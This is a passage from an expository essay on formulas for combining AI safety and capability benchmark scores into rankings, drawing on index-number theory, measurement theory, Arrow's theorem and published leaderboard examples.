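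TOPSIS, a popular related method that Ching-Lai Hwang and Kwangsun Yoon published in 1981, also measures the distance to a worst point. If d is the distance to the ideal and e is the distance to the worst point, the score is e/(d + e). TOPSIS normally sets both points from the best and worst scores among the options compared, so adding or removing an option can reorder the others. Libra-Leaderboard avoids this because its ideal point is always (1, 1).

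### The minimum rule

The minimum rule scores each method by its lowest component, so strength on other components can't make up for a weakness. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* applies the same idea to a scale where higher numbers mean more risk. It rates a model from 1 to 5 on several risk criteria and uses the highest rating as the model's overall risk category, so low risk on the other criteria can't lower the category.

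The rule works well for sorting models into levels of oversight, where the purpose is to find the worst problem, but less well for choosing between models, because it ignores everything except the lowest score. A model with .50 on both components ranks above one with .49 and .99. It also ties with a model that scores .50 and .99, although that model is equal on one component and much better on the other. Comparing the next-lowest scores breaks such ties, but still ranks the model with .50 on both components above the one with .49 and .99.

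The minimum rule also assumes that equal scores on different components are equally bad. In the SemEval competition, an MMLU accuracy of .494 means the model has lost no accuracy, while a privacy score of .494 means an attack has an AUC of about .75 or .25, far from the chance level of .5. An evaluator has to put the components on a comparable scale before their minimum is useful.

### Priority orders and vetoes

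A lexicographic order ranks methods by the most important metric and uses the next one only to break ties. If safety comes first, a model with safety .951 and capability .10 beats one with safety .950 and capability .95. Exact ties are rare, so capability would almost never affect the ranking, and a model that refuses everything would come first.

Treating small differences as ties seems like an obvious fix, but it can make the ranking circular. Suppose that capability decides whenever two safety scores are within .02 of each other:

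| Model | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| A | .960 | .60 |
| B | .945 | .70 |
| C | .930 | .80 |

B beats A and C beats B on capability, but A beats C on safety, because their safety scores differ by .03, which is enough for safety to decide. Each model therefore loses to another, and none comes first. Sorting safety scores into fixed bands, such as .90 to .95 and .95 to 1, prevents such cycles, but a tiny difference in safety can then decide the ranking if the two scores fall on either side of a band's edge. A threshold is the simplest case, with two bands. SemEval's rule, for example, sorted entries first by whether they passed the MMLU test and then by their final score.

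Outranking methods compare options in pairs. Bernard Roy began developing the best-known family, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. In a simple version, A outranks B if two conditions hold:

1. The components on which A is at least as good as B have enough of the total weight, say 60%.
2. B doesn't beat A on any component by more than a set amount, called the veto threshold.

With equal weights, SHA256 meets the first condition against AILS-NTUA because it leads on two of the three components. But AILS-NTUA leads on MMLU by .168, so a veto threshold of .10 on MMLU would prevent SHA256 from outranking it. AILS-NTUA leads on only one component, so it doesn't outrank SHA256 either, and the method leaves the two entries unranked relative to each other. That is a reasonable result for an adviser who wants to show a decision-maker which choice is hard, but it doesn't suit a competition, which has to name a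 winner.

Unlike SemEval's threshold, a veto depends on the gap between two methods, so it does not exclude a weak model when the other model is equally weak. An evaluator who wants to exclude all useless models still needs a fixed minimum.

### garak's tiered score

garak, NVIDIA's open-source tool for testing the security of language models, combines several of these devices. It attacks a model with sets of prompts called probes and uses detectors to check whether each attack worked. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes how it turns the results into one number:

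1. Give each pair of probe and detector two grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), one for the share of attacks the model withstood and one for how that share compares with other models' results.
2. Keep the lower of the two grades.
3. Take the harmonic mean of these grades within each of the two most important tiers of probes.
4. Average the two tiers, with twice as much weight on the first, and round to one decimal place.

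Because step 2 takes the minimum of the two grades, a model scores low if its own results are poor, even when other models also do badly, or if most other models do better, even when its pass rate is decent. In *reporting*, the proposal that added the score to garak, leondz (2025) argues that any other way of combining the two grades "would conceal important failures".

The later steps can still hide low grades. Suppose a model gets the worst grade on one of ten first-tier pairs and the best grade on everything else. Its first-tier harmonic mean is 3.6 and its final score is 4.0 out of 5. With 50 first-tier pairs, the final score would be 4.8. The harmonic mean penalizes the low grade fairly mildly because grades start at 1 instead of 0, so one bad grade can't reduce the mean to zero. Hiding a low grade matters because garak suggests that, when the tool tests a whole deployed system, any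 pass rate below 100% on a first-tier probe may indicate an exploitable vulnerability.

Grades also reintroduce sudden jumps at thresholds. garak counts a pass rate below 40% as low, so a model that goes from 39% to 40% moves up a grade. The score also depends on a reference set. According to garak's *Calibration*, the tool uses the average and variation across a group of recent models, so a model's grade can fall when the group improves. The developers say these changes are intended and tell users to compare scores only between runs with the same version and configuration.

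In their documentation, they recommend the score only for people who absolutely must have a single number, and they warn that relying on it instead of the full results is a security risk. leondz rejected percentages because 100% would suggest that a system is fully secure, which testing can't show.

### When to refuse a trade

The best reason to rule out compensation is that a high score on one metric can't make up for a low score on the other. When that is true, a threshold is more accurate than a mean. If a law forbids releasing a model that gives instructions for nerve agents, high exam scores can't make the release legal. If a model is too broken for anyone to use, its perfect record of refusing harmful requests has no value, because it couldn't have helped anyone with those requests anyway.

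A threshold can also be a sensible precaution when evaluators don't know how to weigh safety against capability. People who disagree about whether a point of safety is worth one point of capability or ten may still agree that a model close to random guessing is useless. The SemEval threshold was reasonable for this reason. Its exact value didn't decide between the top two entries either, since any threshold from 56% to 89% of the original accuracy would have excluded SHA256 and kept AILS-NTUA.

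The main objection to a minimum threshold is that it can reject a large gain because of a tiny loss. Suppose an entry had scored .96 for the task, .90 for privacy and .365 on MMLU. It would have beaten AILS-NTUA on both the arithmetic mean (.74 to .71) and the geometric mean (.681 to .677), but the organisers would have excluded it for falling .006 below the MMLU threshold. Hardly anyone would value .006 of MMLU accuracy that highly, particularly when rerunning the same code with another seed can change accuracy by .05.

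SHA256 is not such a case. It kept about 10% of the model's general knowledge, compared with 79% for AILS-NTUA, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is the original model's accuracy. It gained .137 on the task score and .047 on privacy, but most of the task gain was above the level a retrained model reaches.

The objection is much stronger against lexicographic orders and the minimum rule than against a threshold, because they rule out trade-offs at every score. A threshold rules them out only at the cutoff, so a mean can still weigh gains against losses among the methods that pass. It therefore seems best to use a threshold only where an evaluator can say what goes wrong below it, and to set it before seeing any results. SemEval's organisers said their threshold was meant to exclude models with badly damaged general abilities, but they didn't explain why the damage becomes unacceptable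 at 75% of the original accuracy rather than at 60% or 90%.

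## What a scoring rule can and cannot satisfy

Every rule discussed so far fails in some cases. Economists and voting theorists have approached the same problem by listing the requirements a good rule should meet, then checking whether any rule meets them all. They have often found that reasonable requirements contradict each other.

### Six requirements

- **Monotonicity:** If a method improves on one component and stays the same on the others, its score should rise. A developer who cuts unsafe responses from 4% to 1% at no cost in capability should get credit for it.
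- **Independence of units:** Multiplying one component by a constant shouldn't change the ranking. If the speed of a safety filter is a component, it shouldn't matter whether the evaluator counts prompts per second or per minute.
- **Consistency across baselines:** An evaluator who divides every score by the untreated model's and one who divides by the retrained model's should get the same ranking.
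- **Independence from other methods:** The order of two models shouldn't depend on whether a third is in the table.
- **Self-duality:** Counting safe responses and counting unsafe ones should give the same ranking.
- **No compensation at the floor:** A method with the worst possible score on one component shouldn't outrank a method that is above the floor on everything. A model that refuses all legitimate requests shouldn't beat a mediocre but usable one.

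The table shows which rules meet them. Two of the rules, mean win rate and pairwise majority, use only the order of the methods on each component. Mean win rate is the share of other methods that a method beats, averaged over the components. Pairwise majority ranks one method above another if it does better on more of the components.

| Rule | Monotonicity | Units | Baselines | Other methods | Self-duality | Floor |
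|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Geometric mean | Above 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | Above 0 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimum | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distance to an ideal point | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios to a baseline | Yes | Yes | No | While the baseline stays | No | No |
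| Arithmetic mean after min-max scaling | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mean win rate | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pairwise majority | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety first, capability to break ties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for safety |

Under the rules that fail monotonicity, an improvement never lowers a method's score, but it may not raise it either. For example, if min-max scaling is applied to two methods and the safer one has a raw safety score of .95, the other gets 0 for safety whether its raw score is .40 or .94.

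No rule in the table meets all six requirements. The rule in the last row comes closest, yet it would give first place to a model that refuses everything. Counting the requirements a rule meets is therefore a poor way to choose one. It makes more sense to ask which requirements matter for a given set of measurements.

### Tests from price indices

The requirements about units and baselines come from the theory of price indices. In *The Making of Index Numbers* (1922), the American economist Irving Fisher compared more than a hundred formulas for summarising price changes between two years. Three of the tests he discussed matter here:

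- **Commensurability:** The index shouldn't change if someone prices coal by the pound instead of by the ton.
- **Time reversal:** The index from year 1 to year 2, times the index from year 2 to year 1, should equal 1.
- **Circularity:** The index from year 1 to year 2, times the index from year 2 to year 3, should equal the index from year 1 to year 3.

Suppose bread goes from $1 to $2 while milk goes from $2 to $1. The price ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, a rise of 25%. If both prices then return to where they started, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and the arithmetic mean is again 1.25. By this formula, prices rose 25% twice, even though they ended where they began. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 both times.

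The arithmetic mean of price ratios passes the first test, since a ratio has no units, but fails the second. Likewise, averaging ratios to a baseline makes a benchmark score independent of units, but the score still depends on the choice of baseline. In the earlier example, where each of the two methods lost when it served as the baseline, the averages were 1.06 and 1.13. Their product is 1.20, but time reversal requires a product of 1.

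An index that passes the circularity test turns comparisons between pairs into a ranking. An evaluator can pick any reference method, compute every other method's index relative to it, and recover the comparison between any two methods by dividing their indices. The comparisons therefore can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A geometric mean with fixed weights passes all three tests, for the same reason that the baseline drops out of its rankings. Chakrabartty (2018), in *Better composite environmental performance index*, recommends a geometric mean for environmental performance partly on these grounds.

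Fisher didn't think a price index should pass the circular test, because its weights should reflect what people buy in the two years being compared. A benchmark usually uses the same weights for every pair of methods, so his objection doesn't apply. But a price index can weight each item by what people spend on it, while an evaluator has no comparable basis for deciding how much safety should count.

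Prices also have no maximum, so self-duality has no counterpart in Fisher's tests. A safety evaluator might want the floor, but index-number theorists often ask for the opposite. Their determinateness test says that an index shouldn't fall to zero when one price does, and the geometric mean fails this test.

### Rankings that survive rescaling

Measurement theory extends the test about units to every arbitrary choice in a scale. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, call a statement meaningful if its truth doesn't change under any rescaling that the scale allows. For example, 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40 degrees Fahrenheit, but the same temperatures in Celsius are 26.67 and 4.44, so "twice as hot" is meaningless. They distinguish three common types of scale:

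- On a ratio scale, such as weight, only the unit is arbitrary.
- On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the unit and the zero are both arbitrary.
- On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, any relabelling that keeps the order is allowed.

A meaningful statement can still be false or useless. For example, someone who claims to weigh 1,000 times as much as last year is wrong whether the weights are in kilograms or pounds.

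Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives an example of a meaningless ranking. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide pollution in the Netherlands fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, so the environment seems to have improved. But expressing the phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen with the same effect multiplies its figure by ten, and the mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls with either unit.

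*Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) shows which rules give meaningful rankings for each kind of scale. It considers only continuous rules, in which a tiny change in a measurement never makes the ranking jump. The table gives the paper's main results for rules that reward every improvement and adds examples from AI evaluation.

| Arbitrary choices | Example | Rules that survive |
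|---|---|---|
| A separate unit for each component | A filter's speed and its memory savings | Weighted geometric mean |
| One unit shared by all components | Percentages written as .90 or 90 | All power means, and some other rules |
| A shared unit, but a separate zero for each component | Two ratings on the same logarithmic scale | Weighted sum |
| A separate unit and a separate zero for each component | Two ratings on unrelated scales | None |

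In the last case, a ranking is meaningful only if one component alone determines it, so improvements on the others don't count. If A leads on one component and B on the other, the numbers don't determine which lead is larger, because either scale can be stretched without changing what it measures. Welsch adds that the same limit applies when one such component is combined with one that has a true zero. Water-quality indices that combine temperature with pollution loads therefore have no meaningful ranking, unless they rank by one of the two alone.

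The first row also shows why the six requirements conflict. A continuous rule that rewards every improvement and doesn't depend on units or on other methods must be a geometric mean, at least for scores above zero, which isn't self-dual. But an evaluator rarely needs both self-duality and independence from units for the same component. Self-duality makes sense only for a quantity with a known maximum, such as the share of safe responses, and such a quantity has no arbitrary unit.

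These results assume that nothing outside the measurements links the scales. When something does, Welsch calls the components commensurable, and a weighted sum works again. For example, a kiloton of phosphorus does about as much damage in water as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so anyone who switches units can adjust the weights to preserve this equivalence. The weights derived earlier from the damage of a harmful answer and the value of a helpful one link safety and capability in the same way.

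### Percentages, ratings and p-values

A refusal rate is one count divided by another, so its zero and unit are fixed. If every component is a percentage, the second row of the table applies, and every power mean gives a meaningful ranking. Measurement theory therefore doesn't determine whether to combine a refusal rate and an exam score with an arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean.

A geometric mean of a safety score and a rating can rank models differently depending on where the rating scale puts its zero. LMArena is a website where people vote between answers from two language models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the site rates models so that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Adding the same number to every rating would therefore predict the same votes, so the zero is arbitrary.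 Suppose model A has a safety score of .90 and a rating of 1,200, and model B has .80 and 1,300. A ranks first under a geometric mean, because its product is 1,080 against B's 1,040. If the site subtracted 800 from every rating, B would rank first, by 400 to 360. A weighted sum would give the same ranking before and after the subtraction, but the evaluator would have to decide how many rating points are worth a point of safety.

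Grades from a language-model judge are harder to classify. A grade of 2 is better than a grade of 1, but the step from 0 to 1 may not be worth the same as the step from 1 to 2. Roberts and colleagues point out that if only the order is certain, comparing medians is meaningful but comparing averages is not.

The steering benchmark AxBench gives each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, takes their harmonic mean, and averages the results across answers. Suppose technique P gets 0, 2 and 2 on 60% of its answers and 2, 2 and 2 on the rest, while technique Q always gets 1, 1 and 1. Q ranks first, by 1.0 to 0.8. If the judge labeled the same three grades 1, 2 and 3, P would rank first, by 2.28 to 2. The benchmark's ranking is therefore meaningful only if the lowest grade stands for zero value. That assumption is defensible for an answer that ignores the question, but the labels alone can't justify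 it.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) averages five safety benchmarks for 24 models. One is scored by accuracy on multiple-choice questions about social bias, and the other four by average ratings from two language-model judges. The paper rescales all the scores to run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't make a rating of .50 equivalent to answering half the questions correctly. A safer approach is to report the share of responses at or above a stated grade, such as "no harmful content". That share is a percentage, like accuracy, and relabelling the grades can't change it. However, it ignores differences among responses on the same side of the cutoff.

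A p-value depends on the size of the test, even though it runs from 0 to 1 and may look like a percentage. If a treated model really differs from a retrained one, doubling the number of test questions roughly squares a small p-value. Two methods with p-values of .01 and .001 differ by a factor of 10 before the doubling and a factor of about 100 after it. Multiplying the p-value by retained utility can therefore rank methods differently on a larger test, even if the methods behave as before.

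The product that Koh and colleagues used is less fragile, at least among methods with small p-values. Their forgetting loss is the negative logarithm of the p-value. A larger test multiplies every such loss by about the same factor, so the order of the products stays the same. An arithmetic mean of the same two losses would not preserve the order. It would be better still to measure the size of the difference between the models rather than the strength of the evidence that they differ.

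### Win rates and Borda counts

An evaluator can avoid most questions about scales by keeping only the order of the methods on each test. HELM, Stanford University's large collection of language model benchmarks, originally did this. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that HELM adopted mean win rate because its tests use different metrics, and averaging metrics on different scales is problematic. When there are no ties, mean win rate gives the same ranking as the Borda count described earlier.

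The price is that every score now depends on who else is ranked. Suppose an evaluator runs three safety tests and two exams, and each method does equally well on all the tests of one kind:

| Method | Each safety test | Each exam | Win rate without C | Win rate with C | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .95 | .60 | .60 | .60 | .81 |
| B | .90 | .80 | .40 | .70 | .86 |
| C | .40 | .70 | | .20 | .52 |

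A ranks above B until C, a much less safe model, is added to the comparison. C ranks below both A and B on the safety tests, so A's lead there doesn't change. On the exams, C ranks between them, which doubles the number of places by which B leads. Adding C doesn't change the mean scores of A and B.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in HELM's results for MMLU. On high school world history, Claude 3 Opus came third when 15 models were ranked by their average place on accuracy, speed and output length. Adding an old Llama 2 model, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude 3 Opus, dropped Claude to fifth, behind GPT-3.5 and a Qwen model. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

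In 2025, HELM's new Capabilities leaderboard switched from win rates to mean scores. Gordienko and colleagues report that HELM made the change because win rates depend on which models are compared and can shift a lot when a model's score on a test varies slightly. Later HELM leaderboards also use mean scores. One of them, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), averages one safety test with six tests of other abilities, so safety gets one seventh of the nominal weight.

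HELM's Long Context leaderboard, also from 2025, can be used to check the second reason because Stanford CRFM published the results of all 11 models on its five tests. GPT-4.1 comes first by both mean score and mean win rate (counting ties as half a win), but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place. GPT-4.1 mini is second by mean score, with .530 to Maverick's .519, and fifth by mean win rate, with .65 to Maverick's .72.

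On one of the tests, four models score between .208 and .216, and GPT-4.1 mini has the lowest score of the four. Each test has 100 questions, so replacing one failed answer with a perfect one would raise GPT-4.1 mini's score on that test by .01. This would raise its mean win rate to .71 and move it from fifth place to second, but would raise its mean score by only .002.

The switch brings back the problem win rates were meant to solve. The models' scores on the summarising test range only from .11 to .18, while their scores on one of the question-answering tests range from .35 to .70, so differences in summarising hardly affect the mean. HELM's scoring method is unlikely to change soon, since the project has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

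Pairwise comparisons also hide how the tests divide. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two groups of users who produce identical results for every pair of models. In the first group, 60% rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, opinions are spread out. The pairwise results rank the models from a to f in both groups, although f is the favourite of 40% of the first group and of nobody in the second. Similarly, if 60% of the tests were exams that ranked the models from a to f and the other 40% were safety tests that ranked them in reverse, the safest model would come last.

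### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule based only on order has a defect of some kind. With metrics as the voters and models as the candidates, his theorem says that no rule can meet all of these conditions once there are at least two metrics and three models:

1. It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
2. It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
3. If every metric puts A above B, the result puts A above B.
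4. No single metric always gets its way.
5. The order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B.

Mean win rate violates the fifth condition and "safety first" the fourth. Pairwise majority violates the second because it can produce a cycle. In Gordienko and colleagues' example, which uses the formal logic questions in MMLU, the models rank from best to worst as GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 on accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 on speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 on brevity. GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. In 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, the team found at least one set of three models and three metrics that produces such a cycle.

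A cycle can also mislead a developer who compares each new version of a model only with the previous one. In an example by Welsch, a country measures three pollutants in three successive periods. The second period is worse than the first on two pollutants, and the third is worse than the second on two, yet the third is better than the first on two.

Arrow's theorem does not rule out averaging raw percentages, because a mean uses the sizes of the scores as well as the order of the methods. The mean always gives a ranking, it places A above B when A scores higher on every metric, and the order of A and B depends only on their own scores. But a similar result holds in Ebert and Welsch's last case, where one component again has to decide the whole ranking. Numerical scores help only if the evaluator can say how a gain on one component compares with a gain on another.

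Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks in 2024. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) describes Zhang and Hardt's result as an inherent trade-off between diversity and sensitivity. The more the tests differ in how they rank models, the more the overall ranking shifts after changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding a weak model. This is a problem for scores that combine safety and capability, because evaluators add safety tests to measure something that capability tests don't.

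### When majority ranking works

*Beyond Arrow* replies that the theorem's first condition asks for too much. Real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings, and pairwise majority meets the other four conditions if the rankings have enough structure. Gordienko and colleagues examine three kinds:

- **Single-peaked:** The models fit on a line, such as from small to large, so that each metric has one favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it.
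- **Group-separable:** Any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every metric puts one of the groups entirely above the other, though the metrics may disagree about which.
- **Distance-restricted:** Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two kinds guarantee a ranking only if the number of metrics is odd. Results on MMLU's questions about human aging are a single-peaked example. A newer GPT-4 is the most accurate, followed by an older GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5, and the order is reversed for speed. The older GPT-4 is the briefest, followed by GPT-3.5. If the models are placed on a line with the older GPT-4 in the middle, each metric has a single peak. The older GPT-4 beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

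The team tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics on all 57 subjects. At least one kind of structure held on every subject in 46.5% of these combinations. Pairwise majority gave a ranking without cycles 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. With three metrics, the results depended heavily on which ones they were:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | No cycles |
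|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

Majority voting produces a consistent ranking most easily when most of the metrics measure nearly the same thing, which is also when combining them is least useful. The accuracy metrics all check whether the model's answer matches the correct one and differ only in how much extra text they allow, so they nearly always agree. When two of them are combined with one efficiency metric, the ranking is consistent because the two accuracy metrics outvote the third. An evaluator who combined two similar safety tests with one capability exam would also get a consistent ranking, but it would rank the methods almost entirely by safety.

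Larger sets of models were less likely to have any of the three structures, and 60 of the 83 sets contained only three to five models. A leaderboard of 50 models would probably be even less likely to have one.

### Do safety and capability metrics have enough structure?

*Beyond Arrow* didn't test any safety metrics. With only one safety score and one capability score, pairwise majority doesn't help, because it produces a 1–1 tie whenever the two scores rank a pair of methods differently. It can rank two methods only if one dominates the other, which we can see without a voting rule.

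With three components, ranking methods by which one wins on more components may not produce a complete ranking. In the unlearning comparison by Dorna and colleagues discussed earlier, RMU beats IdkNLL on forgetting and privacy, IdkNLL beats GradDiff on privacy and utility, and GradDiff beats RMU on forgetting and utility, so these three can't be put in order. There is still a clear winner, because SimNPO beats each of the other seven techniques on at least two components.

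The ranked entries at SemEval don't even have a clear winner:

- AILS-NTUA beats Mr. Snuffleupagus on the task score and privacy.
- Mr. Snuffleupagus beats ZJUKLAB on privacy and MMLU.
- ZJUKLAB beats AILS-NTUA on the task score and MMLU.

Neither set of results can be single-peaked or group-separable, since either structure would rule out cycles among three metrics. Without the threshold, pairwise majority would have ranked SHA256 first, because it beats every other team on both the task score and privacy. Majority voting ignores the size of each gap, so SHA256's near-total loss of general knowledge would have counted the same as a narrow defeat.

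Two comparisons can't establish how common such cycles are, but there are other reasons to expect little structure. Two of the agent safety benchmarks that Wang compared ranked the models in almost unrelated orders, so safety tests may not rank models as consistently as accuracy metrics do. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* reports three to five independent dimensions, but only for the top half of each leaderboard. Across all models, the scores vary along the equivalent of just 1.9 to 2.6 dimensions. If this pattern holds more widely, a single line from one kind of model to another describes the leading models worst, even though most readers want to know how those models rank. That analysis also left out safety benchmarks.

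*Beyond Arrow* also has a procedure for metrics without the right structure. The evaluator first checks whether pairwise majority gives a ranking anyway. If it doesn't, the evaluator looks for a model that beats every other, and failing that, for a shortlist, which is the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning tasks, only four had one of the three structures, but 40 gave a ranking and another 21 had an overall winner. Of the remaining 19, 18 gave a shortlist. At SemEval, the shortlist of ranked entries would be the three teams in the cycle, and somebody would still have to choose among them by weighing task score, privacy and general knowledge.

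### How hard a leaderboard is to manipulate

Developers have an incentive to exploit whatever rule a leaderboard uses. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* considers a developer who trains a model on some of the test questions. For each model on two leaderboards, Gordienko and colleagues calculated the fewest tests its developer would have to train it on to reach first place, assuming it would then score perfectly on those tests and keep its old scores on the rest. The table gives the median across models.

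| Rule | MMLU: 22 models, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard: 4,507 models, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The arithmetic mean is easy to manipulate because a developer can focus on improving the tests where the model is weakest. Raising one test score from .20 to 1.00 adds as much to the total as small improvements on dozens of others. Under mean win rate, beating a rival by .80 counts no more than beating it by .01, so the developer has to overtake rivals on many tests.

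The difference is smaller for models already near the top, which are the most likely to try this. On MMLU, 3 of the 22 models could reach first place under the arithmetic mean by training on five or fewer subjects, compared with 1 under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares are 0.98% under the arithmetic mean and 0.49% under mean win rate, and pairwise majority does slightly better, at 0.33%.

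These figures don't transfer directly to composites of safety and capability. Mean win rate is robust in the study because models have dozens of tests on which to overtake rivals, while many safety composites have only two or three components. A developer also doesn't need the test questions to get a perfect score on harmful prompts, since a model can refuse them all. The study assumes that a model's other scores don't fall. Refusing everything harmful would usually lower them, but this might barely change a composite with many safety tests and few tests of usefulness.

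The study also keeps the set of competing models fixed. Under mean win rate, a developer can raise one model's rank by entering another. In the example with three safety tests and two exams, B's developer could have moved B from second place to first by submitting C, without changing B.

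## How often published rankings change

Several research teams have recomputed their own rankings with other formulas, and most report that the order hardly changed. In the unlearning comparison by Dorna and colleagues, however, GradDiff ranked second under the arithmetic mean and last under the harmonic mean. There are too few checks to estimate how often rankings reverse in general, but the published component scores show why some rankings hold and others don't.

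### Checks that found little change

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of prompting four language models. Some prompts contained worked examples, some gave the model a role, and two led it through several rounds of questions or self-criticism. The competence score averages the results of three tests of moral judgement. The safety score averages the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that the model refused and the share of harmless prompts it answered. The team applied min-max scaling to each test and took the harmonic mean of the two scores.

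| Prompting strategy | Competence | Safety | Harmonic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with reasoning | .967 | .686 | .803 (1) | .826 (1) |
| Examples only | .948 | .695 | .802 (2) | .821 (2) |
| Role | .934 | .636 | .757 (3) | .785 (3) |
| Plan, then answer | .894 | .512 | .651 (4) | .703 (4) |
| "Think step by step" | .827 | .508 | .629 (5) | .668 (5) |
| Plain instruction | .847 | .358 | .504 (6) | .603 (6) |
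| Explicit values | .686 | .396 | .502 (7) | .541 (8) |
| First principles | .845 | .348 | .493 (8) | .596 (7) |
| Thought experiment | .136 | .647 | .224 (9) | .392 (9) |
| Self-correction | .143 | .500 | .223 (10) | .322 (10) |

The team also tried a geometric mean and a harmonic mean that gave half weight to one test on which nearly every strategy did well. The top three strategies kept their ranks, and no other strategy moved more than one place.

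This result is almost inevitable because one strategy dominates the other in 30 of the 45 pairs. The two strategies with worked examples beat the other eight on both components, so they take the first two places under any rule that increases with both. Role prompting dominates every strategy ranked below it except the thought experiment, which scores .011 higher on safety but .798 lower on competence. In a weighted arithmetic mean, the thought experiment would overtake role prompting only if safety had more than 98% of the weight.

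The same formula gives a much less stable ranking of the four models. GPT-4.1 leads on both components, but the other three have opposite orders on competence and safety:

| Model | Competence | Safety | Competence has 80% of weight | Equal weights | Safety has 80% of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .800 | .710 | .780 (1) | .752 (1) | .726 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .722 | .596 | .697 (2) | .653 (3) | .619 (4) |
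| DeepSeek V3.1 | .688 | .626 | .674 (3) | .655 (2) | .637 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .621 | .639 | .623 (4) | .630 (4) | .635 (3) |

Claude falls from second to fourth as safety is given more weight. Even with equal weights, an arithmetic mean would put Claude back in second place, with a score of .659 to DeepSeek's .657.

Thomas and colleagues also checked whether extreme results had distorted the min-max scaling. Removing the best single run, GPT-4.1 with role prompting, changed only role prompting's score. The minimums and maximums used for scaling evidently stayed the same, so this step didn't test the effect of changing them. When they also removed the worst run, the other strategies' scores changed slightly and the top two strategies swapped places.

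Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, compared eleven techniques for stopping the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from producing harmful pictures. Their score is the harmonic mean of safety, adherence to the prompt, image quality and robustness. Robustness measures whether the safety survives further training on harmless pictures:

R = 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/τ))

Δ is the increase in harmful output after that training, in percentage points, and τ controls how sharply the score changes with Δ. With the default τ of 1, the score is .50 if harmful output doesn't change and .27 if it increases by one point.

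The team tried nine variants, three each for the normalisation, the weights and τ. The rank correlation with the original order was at least .964, and the same three techniques stayed on top. The accompanying text mentions only one change in order, a swap between the bottom two techniques. Recomputing the ranking from the published components gives the same correlations for the changes in τ but shows more changes in order. With a τ of 5, all the robustness scores move closer to .50, which helps techniques whose main weakness is robustness. Scissorhands drops from eighth to tenth, and the techniques in sixth and seventh place swap.

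ESD's third place is also less secure than the check suggests. It leads SPM by only .866 to .865, and both have a robustness score of .684. Five of the nine variants change only how robustness is calculated or weighted, so they couldn't have reversed the two methods. The team never replaced the harmonic mean. Replacing it, using the published components, leaves the top seven in order and again drops Scissorhands to tenth.

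Cao and colleagues ranked 13 models on financial queries, without a safety test. They checked the ranking by leaving out each of its nine metrics in turn. Five omissions changed nothing, and the other four each swapped one pair of neighbours. Taking the median swapped only the models in eighth and ninth place (.589 and .585), as did the regrouping described earlier. Replacing the language model that graded the answers swapped two pairs, including second and third place.

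The organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition also reported a stable ranking. The 1,121 teams had to make a model that estimates people's ages forget the photos of some of the people in its training data. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) describe the score as a product:

forgetting × (accuracy on the remaining photos) × (accuracy on test photos)

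Each accuracy is relative to that of a model retrained without the deleted photos. To measure forgetting, the organisers produced many treated and retrained models with different random seeds and checked how easily an attack could use the models' outputs to tell the two groups apart.

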